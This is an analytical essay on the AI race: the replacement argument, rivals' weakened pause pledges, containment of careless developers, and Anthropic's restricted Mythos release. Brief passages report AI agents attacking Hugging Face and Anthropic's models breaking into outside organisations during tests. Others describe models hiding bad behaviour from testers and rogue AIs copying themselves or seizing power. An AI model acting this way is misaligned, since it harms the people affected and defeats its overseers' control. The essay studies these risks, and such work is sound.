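The claim that a careless developer would simply replace a careful one rests on three premises:

1. The careless developer would build dangerous AI anyway, and about as soon.
2. The world is safer with the careful developer at the frontier than without it.
3. The careful developer's own progress doesn't speed the careless one up.

Whether the careful developer reduces the risk by staying in the race depends on how the two developers' risks combine. Suppose it has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its careless rival has a 20 percent chance. If only the first to finish can cause one, and each is equally likely to finish first, the risk is 11 percent with both in the race and 20 percent if the careful developer quits.

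If the failures are independent and either one is enough to cause a catastrophe, staying raises the total risk from 20 percent to 21.6 percent, because the rival will build its system either way and the careful developer's system could also fail. Staying lowers the total only if it brings the rival's risk below about 18.4 percent, for example by giving the rival a safeguard to copy. That is a reduction of only about a twelfth, so one good idea might be enough. But if competition also made the rival lose a year of safety work and raised its risk to 23 percent, the careful developer would have to lower that risk by 4.6 percentage points just to bring the total back to 20 percent.

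Good ideas do spread between companies. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (recorded in July 2025), Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues that a frontier company can invent safety measures cheap enough for others to adopt. It can also make responsible practices an advantage in recruiting. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

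Outsiders can't check how often this happens. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates may name a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic. The companies that most need better safeguards may also be the slowest to copy them. In July, FAR.AI broke xAI's safeguards for $58 with kinds of attack that other developers already defended against.

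Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says that a company can pull others towards better practices without being the leader, though less powerfully. So instead of leading or quitting, a careful developer could stay a few months behind the leader. It would still have very capable models to study and some influence over its rivals, but would do less to speed up the field. The replacement argument gives such a developer a good reason to stay in the field, but a good reason to be first only if the winner decides the outcome, or if the extra influence from leading outweighs the extra acceleration.

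### Would the rival get there anyway?

If one leading company stopped, another would probably reach any given capability soon after the first would have. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones.

The argument that a rival would reach the same level anyway is overstated for developers further back, because some of their progress comes from copying the leaders. In the earlier calculation, copying cut the time a follower needed to catch up from 10.5 months to five. Without a leader to copy, the follower would still have reached that level, but perhaps half a year later.

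A single company's exit would make little difference to followers, since they could copy OpenAI's models instead of Anthropic's. If all the leading companies slowed down, followers would have less to copy. The replacement argument is therefore much stronger against one company stopping alone than against all of them stopping together.

### From an argument to a policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was the first such framework and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Most readers thought the policy included a promise to pause if Anthropic couldn't make its models safe enough. The promise always had an exception for careless rivals, and that exception grew over time.

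| Version | What Anthropic promised by default | What a careless rival could change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Not to train or deploy models able to cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | The same | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent ones |
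| February 2026 | To keep safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones | Anthropic need not adopt the stronger safeguards that it recommends to the whole industry |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the reason for the latest change. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer study how to make AI safer. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It kept the passage in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

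Version 3.0 still contains two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one:

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
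- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

For less capable models, even ones that could help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, Anthropic promises to maintain its present protections whatever its rivals do, but it does not promise to pause. It previously committed to security good enough to keep foreign governments from stealing its models, but now lists this as a recommendation for the industry instead.

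Much of the rest has become public goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but not binding. In February 2026, for example, it set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

Other companies had already said that their safeguards could depend on what rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, would announce the adjustment publicly, and would stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote the same year that its use of the measures in its own framework might depend on whether others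 in the field adopted similar ones.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. According to Axios, the panel called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse. The July finding is consistent with that fear but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had their clauses about rivals when Anthropic rewrote its policy.

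### Was the old promise worth keeping?

One argument for dropping the promise is that it gave Anthropic a reason to fool itself. If announcing that a model had crossed a danger threshold would have forced a ruinous pause, staff would have been under pressure to conclude that it hadn't. Without the threat of a pause, the argument goes, the company can more readily admit that a model is dangerous. Under the new policy, it publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

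Defenders of the change also doubt that one company pausing alone would alarm anyone. A company may spend years unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If it had stopped all development instead, governments might well have concluded that it was exaggerating the risk, and its rivals would have hired its staff.

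However, a promise can be useful even if the company would probably break it. Williams and Freund point out that deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. A report in which the company admits unacceptable risk but justifies deployment is unlikely to draw the same reaction. They also think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, though they already doubted Anthropic would pause. Their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative, but they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep.

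I find the case for honesty persuasive, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic promised so little in place of the pause. Anthropic could have promised more without handing the lead to a careless rival. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability.

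### How one careless company can lower everyone's care

When companies' safety promises depend on what their rivals do, a careless developer can raise the total risk without causing an accident itself. Suppose three developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a fourth has an 18 percent chance, and their failures are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 22.8 percent. If the three careful developers respond to the fourth by dropping precautions until each has a 10 percent chance, the total rises to 40.2 percent.

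Without the fourth developer, the other three would each have kept their risk at 2 percent, for a total of 5.9 percent. The careless developer therefore adds about 34 percentage points to the total, nearly twice its own risk. It can raise the total without releasing anything, as long as the others believe that it soon will. Similarly, in Polborn's model every player ends up as unrestrained as the least restrained one.

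Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is particularly easy to block, because it applies only if all the relevant ones are careful. Suppose there are five, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being able to show that catastrophic risk is contained. The chance that all five can is only 33 percent. A company that takes excellent precautions but keeps them secret would also prevent the promise from applying, since Anthropic requires strong evidence. A careless developer that is far behind would not, because the promise covers only competitors that have a highly capable model or soon will.

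Each company also judges for itself how careless its rivals are, and it saves time and money by judging them harshly. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment publicly, which offers some protection. When a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors.

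The same dependence on rivals' standards could make companies more careful. If the least careful of the leading companies improved, Anthropic's promise to match the others would take effect, and OpenAI would lose its reason to relax its own standards. A regulator that raised only the least careful company's standards might therefore improve everyone's.

### Marginal risk

The comparison with rivals is usually a claim about *marginal risk*, the risk one developer adds given what the others are already doing. This is sometimes the right thing to measure. For example, if anyone can already download a model that gives good instructions for making a nerve agent, withholding an equally capable model prevents little harm.

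Critics object that we don't accept this reasoning from people in other dangerous lines of work. If a laboratory had a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, it couldn't excuse itself by pointing to another laboratory that was equally dangerous. The excuse fails even if only marginal risk counts, because the second laboratory raises the combined monthly risk from 1 percent to 1.99 percent, so its marginal risk is almost as large as its absolute risk. Marginal risk is much smaller than absolute risk only if the others' risk is already very high or if the failures would happen together. So if a developer says its marginal risk is tiny, the risk from other developers may already be very high.

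Another objection is that many small increases add up. If ten companies each raise the danger by 1 percent a month, it grows by about 10 percent a month. After a year, the 120 increases make the danger 3.3 times as great (1.01¹²⁰). Each company could truthfully say at every step that it had made things only 1 percent worse. A company that wanted to take a big risk could also split it into small steps, waiting each time for its rivals to catch up.

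The baseline for measuring marginal risk shifts as the companies themselves change. They could avoid this problem by measuring every increase against the level of risk on a fixed date, or by agreeing on how much risk the whole industry may add in a year. Anthropic does neither, but it has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks its marginal contribution is small. If it relies on marginal risk when the industry's overall risk is high, it must also publish what it knows about competitors' precautions and what it has done to encourage regulation.

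### Do the companies want to race?

Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, emphatically disagrees with the many people worried about the race who see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to go slowly but speeds up for fear of losing. On their view, a company that races is part of the problem. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that too many of the participants don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He suspects some would gladly accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world for a 10 percent chance of the most successful business ever. He thinks they would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, and would find it easier to recruit people who want to win.

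Karnofsky accepts that you shouldn't do something, such as littering, if the world would be better off when everyone who thinks like you refrains from it. But he thinks AI development passes this test. He expects that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off overall, even though he would like progress to be slower.

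His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, which gives him a large financial stake in the conclusion that the company should carry on. His prediction is also hard to test, since nobody can observe what would happen if all the worried people left.

Karnofsky's view is hard to reconcile with the policy itself, in which Anthropic blames "a collective action problem". The two are compatible if the careful companies would like to slow down together but the careless ones wouldn't join them. An agreement among only the careful companies would then fail, and only rules that bound everyone would work. Karnofsky also thinks that AI can't be made really safe without government policy. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*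 (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry slow down. (An open letter in July had also called for "pacing the frontier".) His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

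His plan had three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow anything down. Any slowdown would depend on others. Amodei wanted the US government to exempt the companies from antitrust law so that they could discuss one, and he compared a possible speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles.

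Two rivals replied the same day. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. These replies are some evidence against Karnofsky's view that most participants want to race, but it is easy to agree in public. Altman's promise is better evidence than Musk's endorsement because it commits OpenAI to something outsiders can check.

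Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and a voluntary accord between the White House and leading AI companies recommended similar steps. But thezvi reports that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it would propose a policy on the pace of AI development by mid-January.

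On 30 November Anthropic went further and slowed down on its own, moving the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also reassigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted this, unlike the summer's pauses. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

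*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, although the replacement argument implies that slowing down alone should have hurt the company badly. One day's share price proves little, and six weeks is a short delay. Epoch AI's best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so six weeks amounts to 1.6 points, less than the margin of error on a single model's score. But the delay does show that a leading company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals.

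Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. Only the first is a version of the replacement argument, since the other two would apply even if Anthropic had no rivals. For this reason thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by everyone. If he wouldn't, careless rivals are not his main reason for going ahead.

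## Can careful developers protect the world from a careless one?

A careless developer can decide what happens to everyone only if nobody stops its system in time. Careful developers and governments might keep it from deploying dangerous AI, or keep that AI from causing a catastrophe once it is running. If such *containment* were reliable, the weakest-link argument would fail. Containment looks more achievable against hacking than against engineered pathogens. But when Anthropic gave defenders early access to a powerful hacking model in April 2026, finding flaws in open-source software proved much easier than getting them fixed.

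Imperfect containment can still greatly reduce the risk. In the earlier uneven group of ten developers, stopping nine failures in ten from becoming catastrophes would cut the total risk from 19.7 to 2.0 percent. Removing the careless developer would cut it only slightly more.

### What careful developers would have to do

Careful developers probably need powerful AI of their own to contain other people's AI. If they all stopped building, careless developers would eventually have the strongest systems. Careful developers therefore have to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them, but if they rush, they may cause a disaster themselves. Some AI safety researchers compare this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can kill all the runners.

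On this view, careful developers and governments have six kinds of work to do:

- *Make their own AI safe.* This may take much more than making it safe enough to sell. Training can remove the bad behaviour that testers notice while teaching the model to hide the rest until nobody can stop it.
- *Measure the danger.* Researchers might deliberately train a weak model to deceive people, for example, to show others that it can happen. If the danger turns out to be small, careful developers can speed up.
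- *Avoid races.* Two companies that would both prefer to go slowly could share safety research or even merge, if antitrust law lets them.
- *Share information selectively.* Safety techniques should spread widely and model weights shouldn't spread at all. Demonstrations of what new AI can do are a harder case, because they warn the public but also encourage rivals.
- *Monitor everyone.* Companies might start by testing their own models voluntarily. Governments could later make the tests compulsory and use sanctions, or in an emergency force, against projects that ignored them.
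- *Deploy safe AI for defence.* It could find and close security holes before a dangerous system exploits them, and compete with that system for money and allies.

Only the last two stop a careless developer's system directly. The others make careful developers safer, win over some careless ones, or keep careless ones further behind. Companies already do a little of all this for commercial reasons, but customers have no reason to pay for as much of it as containment might need.

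Relying on careful developers to contain dangerous systems is worrying even if safety is cheap. Suppose a safe system costs only 10 percent more than a dangerous one. If many developers can build either, some will probably build the dangerous one to save money, and the others will have to contain every dangerous system that results. If they have an independent 90 percent chance of containing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 10 percent with a single system but 65 percent with ten. To bring that back to about 10 percent, they would need a 99 percent chance of containing each of the ten, or 99.9 percent if there were a hundred.

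A developer that builds powerful AI to protect everyone else also has to judge when its own system is safe enough to use, and may easily convince itself that the system is safer than its rivals'. Anthropic's models began breaking into outside organisations during tests in April 2026, the same month the company started its programme for defenders.

Governments can already contain some developers. In June, for example, the US Commerce Department had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 suspended. But Anthropic is an American company, and the model ran on computers it controlled. A similar order couldn't recall copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

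### Why good AI might not stop bad AI

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to protect people in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence. People may not trust the good systems with enough power to defend them. Defenders may lack resources, or may find that the only real protection is to prevent bad AGIs from existing. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

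The remaining options are extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. They could hand their defence to friendly AGIs that they could no longer correct or switch off, or build an enormous defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. Byrnes considers all of these unlikely, partly because responsible actors would be reluctant to use AGI aggressively.

Careful developers have good reason to be reluctant to deploy an AI that could stop every dangerous system in the world. Such an AI could probably also take over, so its owners would have to be very sure it wouldn't. If it has to wait for human permission at every step, it may be too slow to stop an attacker that doesn't wait.

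The law also restricts defenders more than attackers. A rogue AI can steal money and copy itself onto servers it has hacked. A law-abiding security company can protect its customers' computers, but it can't break into a rival's data centre to delete a model it considers dangerous. The police usually need evidence of a crime in their own country, and an army that acts abroad may start a war. But defenders can openly hire staff, buy chips and ask the authorities for help. These advantages would probably be decisive in a struggle that lasted months, but almost worthless if it were over in an afternoon.

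### When every AI obeys its owner

Containment may be necessary even if researchers solve the loss-of-control problem. Suppose every AGI reliably does what its owner wants. The first owner could use their AGI to stop anyone else from building one, for example by sabotaging rival projects and then monitoring the world for new ones. People in AI safety call this a *pivotal act*. But the attempt might fail or set off a nuclear war, and a company's leaders may not have the nerve to try. A government is more likely to try, but with a greater risk of escalation.

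Unless someone prevents it, more and more people will own AIs that can improve themselves. Eventually one of these owners might tell an AI to hide, build up its strength and attack. If whoever attacks first wins, even owners who would prefer peace have a reason to attack before someone else does.

Critics answer that this argument treats a pivotal act as too hard for the first owner of a powerful AI but easy enough for a later one. The first owner would have no rivals, so if it couldn't stop everyone else, it would be odd for a later attacker to do so against more and better defenders. The usual reply is that a pivotal act may be possible but so violent that decent people put it off, which lets someone worse act first.

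The critics have a good point about attackers who want to rule the world, but their point is much weaker for attackers who only want to kill people, because those attackers don't need to defeat anybody afterwards. A cult could cause a catastrophe with an engineered virus even if the cult itself was later defeated.

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. Nine states have them, and none has used one in war since 1945. But nine known governments are far easier to deter than thousands of owners, some of them anonymous. Even people who find the argument convincing think that a handful of states with AGI might survive for a while, which is one reason for international limits on who may build it.

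### Could defenders simply copy the attacker?

A more hopeful argument is that careful people will probably control far more resources than a rogue AI. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, paulfchristiano (2019) imagines that unaligned AI (AI that doesn't want what people want) controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. If the AI finds a good way to gain power, humans can tell their own AIs to do the same for them. Humans should then end up with about 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future.

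Christiano doesn't think this is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to start from. He lists eleven ways it could fail, and thinks the most important is that people may not know how to build AI that acts on their behalf at all. Several of the others would help a careless or hostile minority:

- *Humans are fragile.* An AI that doesn't care about people can threaten to release an engineered plague, and people can't copy that threat. The AI may depend on fragile infrastructure of its own, so this could also work the other way.
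- *Some strategies are reckless.* Someone who doesn't mind risking the world's destruction can take gambles that others can't.
- *Threats can beat numbers.* A group with 1 percent of the power could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything.
- *People want other things.* If the AI devotes all its resources to gaining influence and humans devote only a tenth of theirs, its share rises from 1 percent to 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9 percent.

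Christiano thinks recklessness is a fairly minor problem, because it seems much easier to kill everyone on purpose than by accident. This argument offers little reassurance about deliberate misuse. Wei Dai objects in a comment on the post that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. In that case, an AI that respects its user's short-term wishes would do worse than one that answers to nobody.

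The assumption is also about who shapes the distant future, not how many people die along the way. If a plague killed a billion people but the survivors kept 99 percent of the influence, the assumption would still hold. For a catastrophe like that, the exceptions to the assumption matter more than the assumption itself. However, Christiano points out that a majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it, if defence is good enough.

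### Software flaws and pathogens

An attacker usually needs only one way in, so defenders have to guard every route. They can use several layers of protection. If an attack has to get past three independent layers and each stops half the attempts that reach it, only one attempt in eight succeeds. But if the attacker finds another route that only one layer covers, half the attempts on that route succeed.

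Some features of software favour the defender. A correct patch removes a flaw for good and takes almost no effort to copy. In Hirshleifer's terms, writing a patch is a best-shot problem, because one programmer can do it for every user. Developers can also search their own code for flaws before release, when no outsider has seen it.

But the patch does nothing until people install it, and each organisation has to do that for itself. Attackers can also use the patch to find the flaw. This has become more dangerous now that even an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 can turn a security fix into a working attack before users have received the fix.

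The ability to exploit software flaws can appear suddenly. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave its models 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and five attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit in two of the 250 attempts, and the later Claude Mythos Preview did so in 181. The test left out Firefox's other protections, and nobody outside Anthropic had repeated it. Still, someone who judged the danger by Opus 4.6 would have had little warning of what Mythos Preview could do.

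Pathogens are much harder to counter than software flaws, because nobody can protect eight billion people with a software update. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Regulators approved the first widely tested vaccines about eleven months later, and manufacturers then had to make billions of doses.

A fast epidemic leaves little time to develop a vaccine. Suppose 100 people have a new virus when doctors notice it, and the number of infections doubles every four days. After 20 doublings, or 80 days, about 100 million people have been infected. Better designs might cut the time to a vaccine from eleven months to three, but that would still be too late. If masks and other precautions stretched the doubling time to eight days, reaching 100 million would take 160 days, and the three-month vaccine could protect most of those people.

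The best defences against pathogens are therefore those that people can prepare without knowing which pathogen is coming, such as stockpiles of protective equipment. Defenders also have an advantage here that they lack against hackers, who need only a computer once they have an open-weight hacking model. Because a pathogen is a physical thing, someone who wants to make one may have to order DNA from a company that can check what it is for.

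### Using the lag to prepare

If a careful developer reaches a dangerous capability first, the world has some time to prepare before careless ones catch up. Bernardi and colleagues argue that the world should make much more use of this time. They distinguish *adaptation*, which means reducing the harm from AI that people already have, from changing what AI can do or who can get it. Climate policy similarly distinguishes building sea walls from cutting emissions. The OECD estimates that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation, while work on the risks of advanced AI has mostly focused on the AI itself.

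Adaptation can interrupt an attack at three points. For a cyberattack on a power grid:

- *Avoidance* makes the attempt less likely, for example through agreements between countries to prosecute hackers.
- *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to spot intruders.
- *Remedy* limits the damage from a successful attack, for example through spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

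Fixing a failure quickly can keep it from becoming a catastrophe. A six-hour blackout is a nuisance in most places, but one that lasts six weeks could kill a great many people.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the available time an *adaptation buffer*. She accepts that AI may soon help terrorists carry out massive attacks, but she rejects permanent restrictions on access as the main answer because dangerous capabilities soon get cheaper, whatever they cost at first. She compares this to bomb-makers needing less uranium every year. Governments would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

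The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a capability and ends when anyone can get it, so earlier forecasts and later open-weight releases both lengthen it. If forecasters see a capability coming six months before it first appears, and open-weight models are six months behind, defenders have a year. Delaying the release of open-weight models by another six months would give them 18 months. Toner favours both better forecasts and limited delays. She wrote in 2025 that the buffer for pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats.

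Toner acknowledges that defenders may face several new threats in quick succession. Someone may also find a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer of time to prepare. She limits her argument to misuse, because societies have long experience of adapting when bad people get better tools, but none of dealing with machines smarter than people.

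### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tested this approach in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It kept the model from the public and gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Willison, an independent software developer, supported the restriction in the blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

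In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months.

#### What defenders found

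According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The count comes from a survey of only some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as high. It gives no matching figure for how many they fixed.

Partners that own their code can fix flaws quickly. Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Business customers of another Anthropic tool, which used a weaker model already on general sale, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

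Open-source software is the harder case. Companies and governments everywhere depend on it, but volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes a running count:

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the AI found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
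| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The May figures come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the November figures for reports and patches come from Anthropic (2026). Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. To clear it in six months, they would have to patch flaws more than seven times as fast.

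The number of patches is in dispute. In September, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public register of individual flaws (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By November his count had risen only to 217, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The register covers only some of the flaws, and Anthropic says that maintainers fix others without announcing it, so 217 is probably too low. But the backlog is growing on either count.

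#### Why the repairs are slow

People have to check what the AI finds, and there aren't enough of them. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. In May, some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once, and has released a tool that lets them request a scan and sort through the results themselves.

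That moves the work to the volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. According to Poireault, 19 weren't security flaws, and Stenberg had confirmed six, all of low severity.

cURL may be unusual, since outside reviewers confirmed 1,726 of the first 1,900 flaws they checked. But those 1,900 were probably among the most promising, and the model's judgement of severity was poor. Help Net Security reports that of eight published flaws that Mythos had rated critical, only one kept that rating after review. In one case, an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential, which is hard to tell from source code alone. So the backlog contains fewer emergencies than its size suggests, but maintainers can't rely on the AI to tell them which ones to fix first.

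#### How soon others caught up

OpenAI was never far behind, since its GPT-5.5 also made a very large jump in hacking ability in April. Open-weight models took longer. In October, Epoch AI measured GLM-5.3 as six to seven months behind the best models, which put it about level with those of March or April. That isn't a direct comparison with Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 may still have been somewhat weaker. But it suggests that defenders had a head start of about half a year, or a little more, before anyone could download a similar model.

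Half a year is long enough to fix one flaw, but it was far too short to fix thousands at once. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos had found, and the industry usually waits about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that users can update. A single flaw therefore takes about two months to fix, if users do update.

Fixing a flaw also protects people only if attackers would otherwise have found it. After Mozilla made its 271 fixes, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more high-severity flaws in Firefox. Some may have been in new code, but others were probably too subtle for the older model to find. Defenders may therefore need a new head start each time the most capable models improve.

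So far there has been little visible harm. Garrity says attackers are exploiting almost none of the published flaws. This could mean that Project Glasswing has worked, or that the flaws were never as dangerous as Anthropic feared. It could also be too early to tell, because models like GLM-5.3 became available to download only in the autumn.

The head start also depended on which developer built the model first. Anthropic, one of the more careful developers, chose to give up revenue by holding the model back. If a developer that publishes its weights had built it first, attackers would have had it on the same day as Mozilla.

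## Is a world with few builders safer than one with many?

If careful developers can't reliably contain a careless one, governments could try to keep the number of builders small. That would probably reduce the danger of misuse, because a technology that lets one person kill millions becomes more dangerous with every person who has it. But it would give great power to a few people, and fewer outsiders would be able to catch their mistakes. Limiting the number of builders would also be hard, because most of the rules that governments have adopted so far apply to a handful of large companies, while the least careful developer may be a small foreign company or someone with a downloaded model.

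### The two worlds side by side

| | Few builders | Many builders |
|---|---|---|
| Who can build dangerous AI | A handful of companies or governments with billions of dollars' worth of chips | Anyone who can download a model and rent a server |
| What typically goes wrong | A project loses control of its system, or its leaders use the system to seize power | Somebody misuses a system, or removes its safeguards and loses control of it |
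| What a government can do | Inspect every builder, or order one to stop | Watch the whole population, restrict materials such as DNA, or strengthen defences |

Both worlds exist today. Only a few companies are at the frontier, but thousands of organisations can modify an open-weight model. Anyone may be able to download a model with a new capability within a year after that capability first appears. Unless somebody enforces a limit, a world with few builders will therefore become one with many.

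### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument about a world of many builders applies to any technology, not only AI. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and being unable to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

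Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Luckily, a nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a battery, a metal object and some glass. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, some of the students who lost their laboratories would have worked out the reason. Once the secret was out, the police could not have confiscated all the glass. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, explosions destroy many cities, the survivors give up electricity or glass, and the authorities may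 execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three features:

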